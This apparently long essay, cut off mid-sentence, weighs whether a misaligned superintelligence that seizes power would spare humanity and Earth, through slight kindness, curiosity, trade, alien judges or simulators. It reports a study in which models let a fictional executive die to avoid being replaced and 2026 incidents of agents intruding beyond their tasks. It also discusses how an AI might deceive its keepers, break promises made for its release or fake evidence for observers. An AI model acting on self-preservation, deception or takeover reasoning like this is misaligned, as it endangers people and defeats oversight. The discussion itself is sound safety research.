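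By Christiano's definition, a kind agent cares whether existing weak agents get what they want, and its kindness is the share of its resources it would spend on this. People are the only advanced minds anyone has observed, and he thought humanity as a whole would spend much more than a millionth. He read Soares and Yudkowsky as about 90 percent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He saw no good reason to be so confident that an AI would be at least a million times less kind than people.

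He expects an AI to have some kindness because motives tend to be numerous and messy. Suppose, for illustration, that each of an AI's motives has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kind. With 2,000 unrelated motives, the AI would have an 86 percent chance of having at least one kind motive. If all 2,000 came from a single motive, the chance could be as low as 1 in 1,000. Training is unlikely to remove a trace of kindness, because an AI that spends a trillionth of its effort on others does its work just as well.

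Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long run of accidents, such as people needing to trade favours and understanding one another by empathy. Christiano replied that nobody has shown these accidents to be unusually favourable to kindness. If ten separate things each made people a little kinder, other minds probably have ten such influences of their own, and the differences should partly average out.

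The objection he found most convincing is that evolution shaped human instincts before people were clever enough to see when kindness didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training AIs after the AIs become clever. He thinks this matters only if kindness makes an AI do worse in training. It usually wouldn't, since developers reward considerate behaviour, but he agreed that enough training on tasks where kindness seriously hurts performance would eventually remove that kindness.

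Soares replied that "kindness" is underdefined. He argued that an AI might devote a trillionth of its resources to granting people's wishes, and that only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. It is also unclear whether an AI trying to satisfy a baby's preferences would let the baby grow up. Soares also doubted that people are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could instead spend it helping them grow into creatures that understand friendship.

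Christiano answered that most people who found that their help horrified someone would try a different kind of help. Another participant added that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species could leave it alone. Soares still worried that people might agree to every step and end up with an outcome they would never have chosen. But he became somewhat more willing to believe that a misaligned AI would keep and alter people instead of killing them.

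He and Yudkowsky later argued in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, that an AI could easily care about people in the wrong way. It might count nearly all animals equally as "people" and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Or it might scan everyone's brain, put the copies in a simulated world and leave them alone, letting whichever copy first took control rule until the stars died. Its other preferences could also distort its concern for people. It might want to change us, much as someone who loves nature might still want to remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

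Yudkowsky and Soares say these futures are illustrations, not predictions. Most of them start with people alive in some form, so they support the claim that people's lives would go badly more than the claim that everyone would die. The same messiness could also produce unkind motives. One participant in the 2023 exchange asked why an AI whose motives were one trillionth kindness wouldn't also have one trillionth pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano accepted that it might, as he was disputing only the idea that AIs would be indifferent.

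Slight caring of this kind would preserve people, but not necessarily the planet or its other living things. Christiano thought that nobody would have to die if an AI spent a billionth of its resources on people, but that with a trillionth, people might survive only as stored brains. The AI might also protect only those alive now. Another participant said he would spend a large fraction of his own resources to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens.

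### A small share or a small preference

Greenblatt calls an AI slightly caring if it would give up a small share of whatever it has. Critics in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* think an AI might instead have only a small preference for people's survival, which it would drop if it could get something better with the same resources.

One goal that leads to a fixed share is

(1 − s) ln x + s ln y,

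where x is what the AI spends on its other aims and y is what it spends on people. To get the highest total, the AI always spends the share s on people, however rich it becomes. A small preference looks more like

G + kH,

where G is the number of galaxies the AI can use and H is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. The number k is the value of people's survival, measured in galaxies.

Suppose s is a billionth and k is a thousandth of a galaxy. By Ord's figures, the AI loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe, or about three galaxies, if it delays by a year.

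| What the AI expects to control | It gives people a billionth of its resources | It values their survival at a thousandth of a galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the solar system | Can afford to shelter everyone or leave Earth its sunlight, but not to give up Earth's matter | Would give up the whole solar system to save them |
| The reachable universe | Can afford a delay of five years, which may be enough to spare the planet | Would accept a delay of about three hours |

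The more resources an AI expects to control, the more easily a fixed share set aside for people would include the whole Earth. But a fixed preference for people's survival would protect them less, because the AI would lose more by waiting for them. A thousandth of a galaxy is at least 50 million stars. If a day's delay would lose the AI more than that, it could value people's survival above 50 million stars and still refuse to wait.

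One critic thinks a fixed share describes people well, along with minds made of many parts that bargain with one another, but describes most AIs trained by reward poorly. Another thinks a fixed share reflects a human failure to grasp large numbers, and that a mind with this failing would be worse at many other things. Greenblatt replies that people's motives often concern more than how matter ends up arranged. Even someone who mostly wants to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

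Another objection is that an AI might choose to save people if someone asked it once, but saving them could take many steps, and it could change its mind at any of them. If it had a 90 percent chance of sticking to the plan at each of 50 steps, it would finish only about once in 200 attempts. This seems to describe an unreliable AI better than a superintelligence, which could decide once and build machinery to carry out the decision.

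The critics are right that an AI with a preference for people wouldn't necessarily set aside resources for them. Greenblatt's version is also possible, but only if the AI has a particular kind of goal, and that kind of goal isn't made more likely by the fact that saving people would take few resources.

### Leaving others alone

An AI might also follow a rule against taking or damaging what belongs to others. Greenblatt thinks an AI could plausibly respect the wishes of intelligent beings that already exist. If it treated this as a rule, it wouldn't weigh the value of people against that of galaxies, just as most people don't calculate what they could gain by taking apart a neighbour's house.

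A rule like this avoids much of Soares's difficulty, because leaving people alone, unlike making their lives go well, doesn't require an AI to know what a good life is. It only has to know what belongs to them. One of Greenblatt's critics accepts that respect for boundaries may be an unusually natural value for different minds to arrive at, but thinks there are still many ways to put it into practice.

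If the AI treats people as owning only their bodies, it could block their sunlight with a complete Dyson swarm without touching anyone, and they would freeze. The rule protects them only if its boundary also includes Earth's air, temperature and incoming sunlight. With a boundary that wide, the AI would preserve the planet, its living things and its people as they are.

Humans don't follow such a rule very reliably themselves. One commenter imagines a planet whose inhabitants believe the best possible future is one where a superintelligence they build turns them all, including their children, into paperclips. They would object strongly to being rescued, but the commenter predicts that a large faction of future humans would demand a violent intervention anyway. Another commenter suspects that even aliens who wanted humanity preserved would respect our choices more as we respect a tree's than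 as we respect a dog's, since people prune even the trees they love.

A third commenter says that anyone with good reason to expect an AI to respect the wishes of existing beings would have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt thinks commercial training might produce a weak form of this respect by default, since companies want AIs that respect their customers' wishes. But a weak form might be just another small preference for the AI to weigh against the value of galaxies, and a firm rule would be much harder to train.

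### What today's models show

Chatbots usually say they wish people well, but this is poor evidence of what they would do with great power. PJ Media's *Hey, Siri! Why Would AI Want to Kill Humanity?* (2026) describes a user who asked xAI's chatbot Grok on 14 September whether AIs would kill everyone. Grok answered that AIs like it had no desire to kill anyone. When the user then told it to play devil's advocate and be very harsh, it called extinction "the optimal path". Both answers fit what the user asked for, so neither reveals a stable preference.

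Models' behavior is better evidence. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one deliberately extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the model was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it at least some of the time.

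This is evidence against the idea that these models care about people so strongly that they would never sacrifice one. It is only weak evidence about whether they care slightly, because an AI that gave people a billionth of its concern would also have let the executive die when saving him meant losing its position and failing at the goal it had been given.

Caring that slight would be very hard to test for. If a model controlled $1 million, a billionth of it would be a tenth of a cent, and a trillionth would be a thousand times less, so the model might give nothing away and still have a trace of kindness too small to show up. Even if it gave away half the money, it might be doing what it thought its developers wanted.

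Developers train these models to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and then reward them for behaving considerately, which gives Christiano some hope. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, because it could have many reasons for acting nicely that would no longer apply once it had far more options. The 2026 incidents in which agents broke into systems outside their tasks show that a model can talk considerately and still act without restraint. Today's models therefore make it less certain that future AIs will be completely indifferent, but they don't show that any would spare Earth.

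### Curiosity

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, hopes an AI would keep humanity because people are interesting. The News International's *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity* quotes his view that the safest AI is one that is "maximally curious" and seeks the truth above all. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, and that Earth is much more interesting than Mars, which is mostly rocks. He argued that killing everyone would gain the AI very few extra robots or solar cells and lose the information humanity would have produced.

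Musk is right that the AI would gain little by taking people apart, though not necessarily by taking apart the whole planet. In terms of the inequality V − C > W + P, he is saying that V − C is very small and that curiosity makes W larger than that. But he compares people only with rocks or with more copies of the same robot, and a curious AI would have other choices. Patel objected that the AI might be able to turn people into something more interesting. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, pointed out that if identical robots are dull, the AI could make them all different. He added that if the AI has to work out where humanity is going, "nowhere" is the easiest answer to reach.

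In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to xAI's plan by comparing people to chickens. Farmers who wanted eggs bred birds that laid faster and kept them in whatever conditions produced eggs most cheaply. An AI that needed people as a source of truths or surprises would have a reason to breed the most productive ones and house them with as few resources as possible. It would let them live freely only if it also cared about their welfare.

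An AI also might not be curious in the way Musk hopes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* that any capable AI would have to investigate things, but wouldn't have to enjoy it. It could estimate how much a piece of information is likely to help its goals, and look into whatever seems worth the effort. It could even allow for lucky finds. A curious animal might dig at an odd patch of soil and discover something valuable. An AI without curiosity could notice that such digging sometimes turns up something useful, and do some of it as a policy.

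An AI that studied people only because they might teach it something useful would stop once it expected to learn too little to justify continuing. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, in which an AI wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend its first million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe. It would then make the best one forever, without getting bored.

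How much of Earth a curious AI would preserve depends on what it wants to learn. If it wants to know how human history continues without interference, it has to leave the planet, its living things and a large human population much as they are, and keep people from noticing that it is watching. If it wants to know how people respond to new conditions, it will change the conditions. If it only wants to know what people are like now, it could record that and use the planet for something else.

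### What a living planet could still teach

Chakrabarti (2025) gives an AI more practical reasons to wait. He presents them in a letter to future AIs, which updates a 2023 letter by the economist James D. Miller and others, and which he hopes developers will include in training data. He argues that an AI planning to build planet-sized computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and might then discover a use for the life it had planned to destroy. Restoring a lost biosphere could take more resources than preserving the existing one. People are also an example of an evolved intelligent species, which might help an AI that later meets others.

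These reasons could apply even to an indifferent AI, and they can be surprisingly strong. Suppose the AI sees a chance p that a living Earth will teach it something that improves everything it ever does by a share B. Suppose also that it could learn a fraction r of this from scans and samples. Keeping Earth alive is then worth

p × B × (1 − r)

of everything the AI will ever have. If p is 1 percent, B is a millionth and r is zero, this comes to 10⁻⁸, enough to justify a delay of 50 years. If scans and samples would teach it 99 percent as much, the value falls to 10⁻¹⁰, enough for only six months.

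Scans and samples would take up very little room. If there are 10 million species and each has a genome of a billion letters, the genomes together would fill about 2,500 one-terabyte drives. Brain scans would be larger, but at a million gigabytes per person, scans of everyone alive would fit in about 7 kilograms of matter if the AI could store one bit on each atomic nucleus, as Lloyd imagined. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks stored copies would leave the AI with more options than a living Earth, because it could later rebuild the solar system from its records.

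But records contain only what someone thought to record. Genomes don't include the positions of the fungi in a forest floor or what whales learn from their mothers. An exact record of a tree would list the type and position of every atom. That would take many bits per atom, so a memory that stored one bit per atomic nucleus would weigh much more than the tree. An AI that didn't yet know which details mattered would have some reason to keep the original.

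That reason weakens as the AI learns. Bostrom estimates that a planet-sized computer could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in a second, so an AI with such a computer might learn more from simulated Earths than from watching the real one. Chakrabarti seems to expect that his arguments may fail. He asks an AI that has decided to destroy the biosphere to at least make sure first that it can restore everything.

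Scientific value would protect wild places and unusual species better than it would protect most people. A researcher who wanted to understand humans might need thousands, or perhaps a few million living in ordinary societies, but it is hard to see why the research would need all 8.3 billion. Option value protects more, because an AI that doesn't know what it will need has a reason to keep everything. It would leave the planet, its living things and its people largely unaltered until it no longer expected to learn anything from them that its records couldn't provide, and then it would keep only the records.

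### Living things as a cooling system

The scientist James Lovelock thought intelligent machines would need the living world. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep Earth fit for life. In his book *Novacene* (2019), he predicted that electronic beings would think thousands of times faster than people and see us roughly as we see plants. But he expected that both machines and living things would be in danger if Earth became much hotter than about 50 °C. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, so he thought the machines would want to keep the forests and plankton that help cool the planet.

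Living things help to cool Earth, mainly by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. Plants and microbes break down rock, which then reacts with the gas, and some dead matter gets buried before it can rot. An AI that burned all living things would warm the planet more quickly than the loss of these processes would. The carbon released would add roughly 60 percent to the amount now in the atmosphere and warm Earth by about 2 K. Carbon escaping from the soil would then warm it further.

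An AI could tolerate this warming or prevent it. The efficiency of power stations suggests that machines could run at an average temperature of 67 °C with modest losses. Alternatively, the AI could cancel 2 K of warming by shading about 3 percent of Earth's disc with nearly 4 million square kilometres of thin film in space. That is about a ten-billionth of the area of a Dyson swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. Before the AI had factories in space, though, it would have to launch the film from Earth, which would take about 190,000 Starship flights if the film were made of iron. Keeping the forests would be far easier than that, although the AI could also cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do.

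The timescales don't match well either. The Sun brightens by only about 1 percent every 100 million years, while an AI's industry might overheat Earth within twenty years. Forests can only reduce the greenhouse effect, not remove waste heat. The greenhouse gases people have added trap about 1 percent as much power as Earth absorbs from sunlight. If industry gave off enough heat to warm the planet by 6 K, removing all of those gases would offset only about a ninth of that heat.

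Lovelock's reason would therefore matter most to machines that planned to stay on Earth for a very long time and keep their industry small. They would preserve the planet and enough plants, plankton and microbes to control its carbon, though they might replace wild species with ones designed to do this better. They wouldn't need whales, songbirds or people, and might prefer a planet without people, who burn coal and cut down forests.

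## Whether anyone could pay an AI to spare Earth

An AI that doesn't care about Earth might still spare it if someone paid it to. That payment is P in the inequality V − C > W + P. It might come from people, from aliens the AI meets later, from someone running our world as a simulation, or from agents so far away that the AI could never contact them.

### What people could sell

People could offer the AI their labour, even if it did every job better. Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even when one is more productive at everything. Yudkowsky explains this in the essay that MIRI republished, using two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

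| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, but its lead is larger in buns. If it makes all 60 buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get what they want and save time.

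The calculation compares trading with leaving each other alone, not with conquest. Freedonia gains one hour from the deal, so if taking Sylvania's fields would save it three hours, Freedonia would do better without the Sylvanians. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull carts after cars arrived. Their work wasn't always worth the hay they ate, and some were sent to glue factories. Europe now has about 90 percent fewer horses than in 1890.

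People could end up in the same position. If an AI could run a digital worker as capable as a person on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, competition would push the pay for a person's work down towards the price of 20 watts of power and some hardware. Feeding that person on crops grown under lamps would take about 500 times as much power. Sparing the whole planet would take far more, because Earth intercepts about 20 million watts of sunlight for each person alive, enough to run a million digital workers. An upload running on 20 watts might earn just enough to cover its power and hardware, at least until the AI designed a more efficient worker.

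The economist Noah Smith is more hopeful, arguing that people will keep their jobs as long as computing power is scarce, because AIs will be used for the tasks where their lead over people is greatest. But he accepts that the argument could fail if people had to outbid AIs for electricity or farmland. An AI expanding across Earth would use both.

People might also be useful to an AI in some special way that doesn't depend on price. Unequal species sometimes help each other. In the Ethiopian highlands, gelada monkeys let wolves wander close to their young, and the wolves leave the young alone. The wolves seem to find rodents more easily near the monkeys, and the monkeys may get protection from other predators. People protect honeybees, which they could easily wipe out, because bees pollinate crops.

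But a superintelligence could probably build a substitute for anything people do, whereas wolves can't build a replacement for monkeys and farmers have no cheap substitute for bees. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a person and an AI playing chess as a team beat a person alone but lose to an AI alone. If the AI wanted a variety of opinions, it could design minds that were more varied than people's and used less energy.

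### Law and property

People can also earn income from what they own, as a landlord can live on rent without being good at any job. People and their governments start out owning nearly all of Earth's land, power stations and computers. If AIs respected property rights, they would have to pay to use these, however little human labour was worth.

Some writers think AIs would have good reason to respect people's property. Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that people and AIs might otherwise each attack for fear of being attacked. They think letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue would give both sides a reason to stay at peace. The researcher Matthew Barnett also favours legal rights for AIs, so that AIs with unusual goals can pursue them by working and trading. Hanson argues that AIs would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and that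 robbing people would weaken those laws.

Supporters of this view argue that the strong sometimes trade with the weak. People don't trade with mosquitoes, but perhaps only because nobody can explain the terms to them. If mosquitoes could keep a promise, people might give them stored cattle blood in return for not biting, since that would be easier than hunting down every mosquito. But people would be paying the mosquitoes to stop harming them, and an AI would have that reason to pay people only while they could still harm it.

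Conquest is also a single expense, while people need resources every year. Let r be the yearly value to the AI of what people use, g the yearly value of what they sell it, d its yearly discount rate, and K what a war would cost it, including the risk of losing. Conquest pays if

(r − g)/d > K.

Suppose an AI would lose 100 times as much in the war as it would gain from it each year. If it discounts the future at 5 percent a year, it values the endless gain at only 20 times the yearly amount, so it does not attack. If its discount rate is 0.1 percent, it values the gain at 1,000 times the yearly amount, so it attacks.

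Much of the disagreement is therefore about K. Salib, Goldstein, Barnett and Hanson mostly imagine a world of many AIs and institutions, none of them sure of winning quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence, or an alliance of them, that could win at almost no risk. Even a large K wouldn't guarantee peace. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that both sides in a war could have done better by settling, but each has to choose its strategy while unsure about the other.

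Hanson's argument also requires AIs to respect people's property as well as one another's. European settlers in North America bought furs, deerskins and large tracts of land from Native Americans, and Massachusetts for a time accepted their shell beads as legal money. But settlers also took a great deal of land by force, while continuing to protect one another's property. AIs could treat people the same way. They also might not need human law at all. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they could inspect one another's minds, or jointly build a new AI that they all trusted.

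If property rights did hold, they would protect owners better than they protected Earth. An AI could legally buy up farmland until people who owned none couldn't afford food. Wild animals would have no property rights to protect them. The planet would stay habitable only if enough owners refused to sell, or if the law also limited heat, pollution and the blocking of sunlight.

### Making a deal before release

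People would have the most bargaining power before they let the AI out. They could offer to release it in exchange for a share of everything it later acquired, or for Earth alone.

Soares expects a superintelligence to trick or hack its way past its keepers rather than bargain with them. Even if it couldn't, he argues, it might have no reason to keep a promise made in exchange for its release. Once free, its choice would depend on whether its keepers would have acted differently if it had been planning to cheat. If they were only guessing, perhaps because it seemed 50 percent likely to be honest, they would have released it either way. It would then lose nothing by cheating, and would keep everything.

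A deal to spare Earth works only if people can understand the AI's thinking well enough to tell an honest AI from a dishonest one that has made itself look honest. Soares suspects that anyone who could do this could build a friendly AI and wouldn't need the deal. That may be too pessimistic, since checking whether an AI will keep one promise could be easier than giving it good values. But the promise would have to bind every later version of the AI, including versions far smarter than the one people checked.

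### Aliens as customers

An AI might also find aliens who would pay it for sparing Earth. Hanson and colleagues model "grabby" aliens, civilisations that spread quickly and take over what they reach. On this model, humanity may have appeared early, and an AI spreading from Earth might meet such aliens hundreds of millions of years from now.

Soares thinks an AI might scan people's brains as it killed them and keep the scans in case it met aliens who wanted to buy them. Kind aliens might pay in whatever the AI valued, then give the scanned people a little territory to live in. Storing the scans would take very little matter.

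Taking the scans could be more of a burden. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose at least 400 million stars for each day of delay. It wouldn't stop for a day to scan people unless it expected aliens to give it more than that in return. But it might scan everyone without pausing its other work, or scan only a few thousand people.

### Aliens as judges

Aliens might also judge an AI by how it had treated the people who made it. If it had killed its makers, aliens could conclude that it was ruthless or couldn't plan ahead, and might attack it or refuse to deal with it. Because killing everyone is irreversible, an AI unsure what aliens would think might keep people alive as a precaution. That choice would depend partly on its decision theory, its rule for choosing under uncertainty.

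| Decision theory | Rule | What this means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Choose the act with the best expected effects | The AI spares them only if it expects this to make aliens treat it better |
| Evidential | Choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out | The AI might spare them if that suggests it is the kind of AI that gets along with others, or kill them if that suggests it is the ruthless kind that wins |
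| Functional | Choose as if deciding for every agent that reasons the same way | The AI spares them if it wants similar AIs elsewhere to show restraint too |

The functional version gives an AI the strongest reason to spare people. The AI wants restraint from alien AIs because it might one day be the weaker party. But a rule of sparing only those who might later be useful or dangerous would give it much of that protection while still allowing every AI to kill its makers.

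An AI's good treatment of people may also be weak evidence that aliens can trust it. Suppose sparing Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and the aliens' trust is worth a millionth. An AI that planned to betray the aliens would then spare Earth too. Killing people could still count against an AI, so all AIs might keep their makers alive to avoid suspicion. But this works only if aliens care enough to let it affect their dealings with the AI. Australia, for example, objects to Japanese whaling but still trades with Japan.

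The aliens would also have to check that the AI had really spared people. By the time they arrived, the AI would have had hundreds of millions of years to arrange what they saw. It could kill everyone now and grow a new population from stored genomes when visitors approached, or alter people's brains so that they always smiled. An honest AI could invite observers in and keep durable records, but such records could also be forged. If it is easier to fake happy people than to keep real ones, aliens would have little reason to take the evidence seriously, and the AI would have little reason to provide it.

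If the aliens could read the AI's mind, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, they would learn its intentions directly and wouldn't need people as evidence. The AI might refuse to let them, since opening its mind to a stranger of unknown strength could reveal weaknesses. Its history would then matter more, but that would include its dealings with other AIs as well as with people, and the aliens might care much more about how it had treated its equals.

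### Simulators

An AI that never expected to meet aliens might still worry that its whole world was a test. Rolf Nelson raised this possibility on a mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly discusses it.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) turns this idea into a detailed plan. If people build a superintelligence that shares their values and go on to control many galaxies, they could simulate civilisations on the verge of building advanced AI and wait for an AI in each one to seize power. The AI passes the test if it stops the simulated people from building rival AIs but otherwise leaves them free, and alters itself so that it can't harm them for at least a billion years. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

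An AI that took over our own world couldn't be sure it wasn't taking this test. Let p be the chance it gives to being in such a simulation, and suppose that sparing the real Earth would mean giving up one planet. Sparing Earth is the better choice when

10p > 1 − p,

which is true if p is more than one in eleven.

The reward has to be much larger if sparing Earth delays the AI. In the real world, the AI would lose about three galaxies from a year's delay. If it thought there was a one in two chance that it was in a simulation, the simulators would have to offer more than three galaxies. If it thought the chance was one in a thousand, they would have to offer about 3,000. Matolcsi accepts that the simulators would need to adjust the reward to what the AI expected to lose.

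The plan also requires the AI to bind itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is real, and the simulators treat any serious attempt to find out as a failure. Soares expects an AI to recognise reality, because reality contains far more computing power than a simulation could. For example, the AI could solve mathematical problems that need enormous amounts of computing but whose answers are easy to check. Matolcsi replies that this is a good objection to simulations people could run today, but that a civilisation with galaxies' worth of resources could run far better ones, and could tamper with the AI's senses or even its thoughts.

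Soares also objects that simulators might not reward kindness. They might reward an AI for being good at getting what it wants, or for filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. If simulators who reward kindness and simulators who reward ruthlessness were equally likely and offered equal rewards, they would cancel out, and the AI would do what it already wanted to do. Matolcsi thinks they aren't equally likely, because people who had survived the arrival of superintelligence would have an obvious reason to simulate that period. He hopes that AIs will read his proposal as evidence that some people would do so.

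That makes his simulators easier to imagine than ones who want corkscrews, but they would also face competition. Lucius Bushnaq points out in the comments that an AI that had conquered the universe could run simulations too, so that its younger self would expect to be in a world where it could safely ignore people. If AIs usually win, they would have far more resources for this than people. Matolcsi answers that the rewards would use far more resources than the simulations, and that an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible wouldn't make such generous offers.

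People might also fail to keep the promise. The programmer Wei Dai objects that nobody alive today can bind people in the far future, who will be safe and may have better uses for ten planets. He compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures when he grows up. Matolcsi replies that a rich adult probably would honour such a vow if it took only a hundred-millionth of his money.

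Even an AI that accepted all of this might kill a great many people while taking power. Matolcsi proposes giving the AI fewer planets the more people it kills, but an AI racing a rival could gain more by winning quickly than it would lose in planets.

### Trade without contact

If our world is real, the AI that spares us never meets the simulators, who exist only in worlds where people succeeded. Matolcsi therefore considers his plan a form of acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by predicting each other's choices. For example, suppose two copies of one program play a game in separate rooms. Each can work out that the other will make the same choice, so each cooperates if it prefers both cooperating to neither cooperating. In Matolcsi's plan, people in successful worlds make some paperclips because they predict that AIs in failed worlds will spare people in return.

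Soares agrees that an AI might trade in this way, but he objects to the idea that AIs with the right decision theory would automatically be generous to people. Such an AI cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants, and takes advantage of anyone who would have cooperated whatever it did.

An AI that follows causal decision theory would turn down a purely acausal deal, because its choice has no effect on the other side. It could still respond to Matolcsi's simulations, because if it is in one, its good behaviour would cause the reward. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* warns against assuming that agents with acausal decision theories will gain more resources than others, so the AI that takes over might not have an acausal decision theory.

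Soares and Matolcsi discuss how much people in successful worlds could offer an AI, using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which random quantum events split the universe into branches. Each branch has a weight, which works like a probability. If successful branches have a tiny share of the weight, people in them can buy only a tiny share of what the AIs control in failed ones. Soares calculates that if success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, people in the successful branches could give up everything they had and still struggle to buy one star.

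An estimate that humanity has a 20 percent chance of success doesn't mean that it succeeds in 20 percent of quantum branches, because the outcome may already be nearly settled without our knowing which way. Matolcsi and Greenblatt reply that quantum events affect who gets born and who falls ill, and so who works on AI safety. Greenblatt argues that Soares's birth depended on a little quantum luck, so if his work reduced the chance of an AI takeover by just one in 10 billion, a few quantum events decades ago could have changed the odds by far more than one part in 2⁷⁵.

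Soares agreed that 75 such events would probably be plenty if they started 50 years ago, but he thought they would be far too few for people who could already hear the AI's self-replicating factories coming.

Who would be paying depends on when their branch split from ours. Branches that split last year contain nearly all the same people, who would remember their friends here and might want to save them. But if failure was almost certain by then, hardly any of those branches succeeded. Branches that split centuries ago may include many more successes, but the people in them are strangers to us and have a vast number of other failed worlds to consider.

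Soares had argued that distant rescuers couldn't tell which AIs really existed, and would waste their offers on imaginary ones. While trying to work out the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, he conceded that rescuers could avoid this by watching young civilisations in their own part of space until one was about to launch a dangerous AI. He also accepted that aliens who honour this kind of agreement might make up more than a negligible share of those who would rescue us.

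But he still thinks the plan amounts to selling people to aliens, and that it doesn't help for the aliens to hide as simulators. If they would pay an AI two stars for giving its makers one star, they could buy the makers from it openly. The aliens would have their own reasons for buying, so he expects any future we got this way to be "weird rather than nice".

### The cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests a less specific kind of influence, from powerful beings elsewhere who may form a "cosmic host" whose preferences or agreements create norms for everyone. According to Mindplex's *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host*, the host might influence regions it didn't control by modelling how others would behave. Bostrom thinks we may have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms, and might also want it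 to look after us in our old age.

A norm against killing one's makers would protect people, but the cosmic host might have no such norm. Bostrom warns that an exclusive focus on human welfare may itself be objectionable, so the host might prefer to see Earth's matter put to some common use. *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes that he also allows that the host's members might be united, unconnected or in open conflict. The essay itself questions whether aliens would be rational and want to expand, and whether very different minds would end up thinking alike. Without some agreement among the host's members, an AI trying to please them wouldn't know what to do.

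### Who would pay for us, and what they would get

Anyone rich enough to pay an AI to spare Earth could buy other things instead, and Soares asks why distant benefactors would choose us over, say, giant gold obelisks. If they wanted more happy people, they could create them at home, or in any universe with a friendly AI, instead of paying a hostile one. Other AIs in failed branches could also make competing offers, perhaps offering the benefactors two of their own planets for every planet the benefactors filled with staples.

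Matolcsi answers that some people care about saving existing lives, even when the same resources could create more. He admits that the trade is bad for anyone who only wants as much happiness as possible, since it gives up several planets to save one, but it appeals to people who don't want their friends and their friends' children to die. That motive is believable, and a small minority could fund the plan. But the motive is strongest in branches that split from ours recently, which may have the least to spend.

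The rewards that Matolcsi proposes would also affect what an AI chose to save. He would give it ten planets for leaving people alone on Earth, and two for letting only some of them live on in freedom. It would also get two if it killed everyone physically but kept running them as uploads, provided that the uploads were conscious in the way people are. At even odds of being in a simulation, an AI would choose Earth over uploads only if sparing Earth meant giving up less than eight planets more than running the uploads would. A patient AI loses nearly 5,000 stars for every second of delay, by Ord's lower count of stars. It would therefore choose whichever option was quicker, unless the simulators offered a far larger reward for Earth than for uploads.

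Other buyers could get what they wanted without a planet too.

| Who pays | The least an AI might get away with |
|---|---|
| Employers of human labour | Running the few uploads worth their electricity |
| Aliens who buy people | Handing over stored brain scans |
| Aliens who judge the AI | Showing them a small population, real or faked |
| Simulators | Whatever it expects them to reward most for the delay involved |

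Soares suggests that distant civilisations could work out what people had been like and run copies of them in their own territory, which might be simpler than paying the AI here. Someone with your memories might then wake up among strangers, while the AI used Earth as it liked.

Even fewer parties would offer an AI something in return for preserving wild nature. Matolcsi's simulators would preserve some of it indirectly by insisting that people live freely on Earth, and he would give the AI up to ten more planets for improving Earth, for example by reducing animal suffering. An AI that expected this reward might keep the forests but redesign much of the life in them.

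## What published estimates say about human survival

Several people have estimated how likely humans are to survive if misaligned AIs take over. Nobody has observed such a takeover, so their numbers are judgements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) likewise says there is no scientific way to determine the odds behind "p(doom)", a nickname for someone's best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

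Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives the most detailed estimate. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. When an online forum featured them, he commented that he wished there had been something better to feature.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power by means other than deals with people that the AIs largely keep. He defines extinction as every human in the universe dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as dead if the AIs change them into someone very different without their informed consent, or upload them in a way they would reject on reflection. People who agree to become uploads count as survivors.

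He thinks AIs would be about 85 percent likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared a little or because someone paid them. He puts the chance that such a motive would not be enough at around 20 percent, since an AI might be impatient, be racing its rivals or never get around to it. The chance that the motive exists and is enough is therefore

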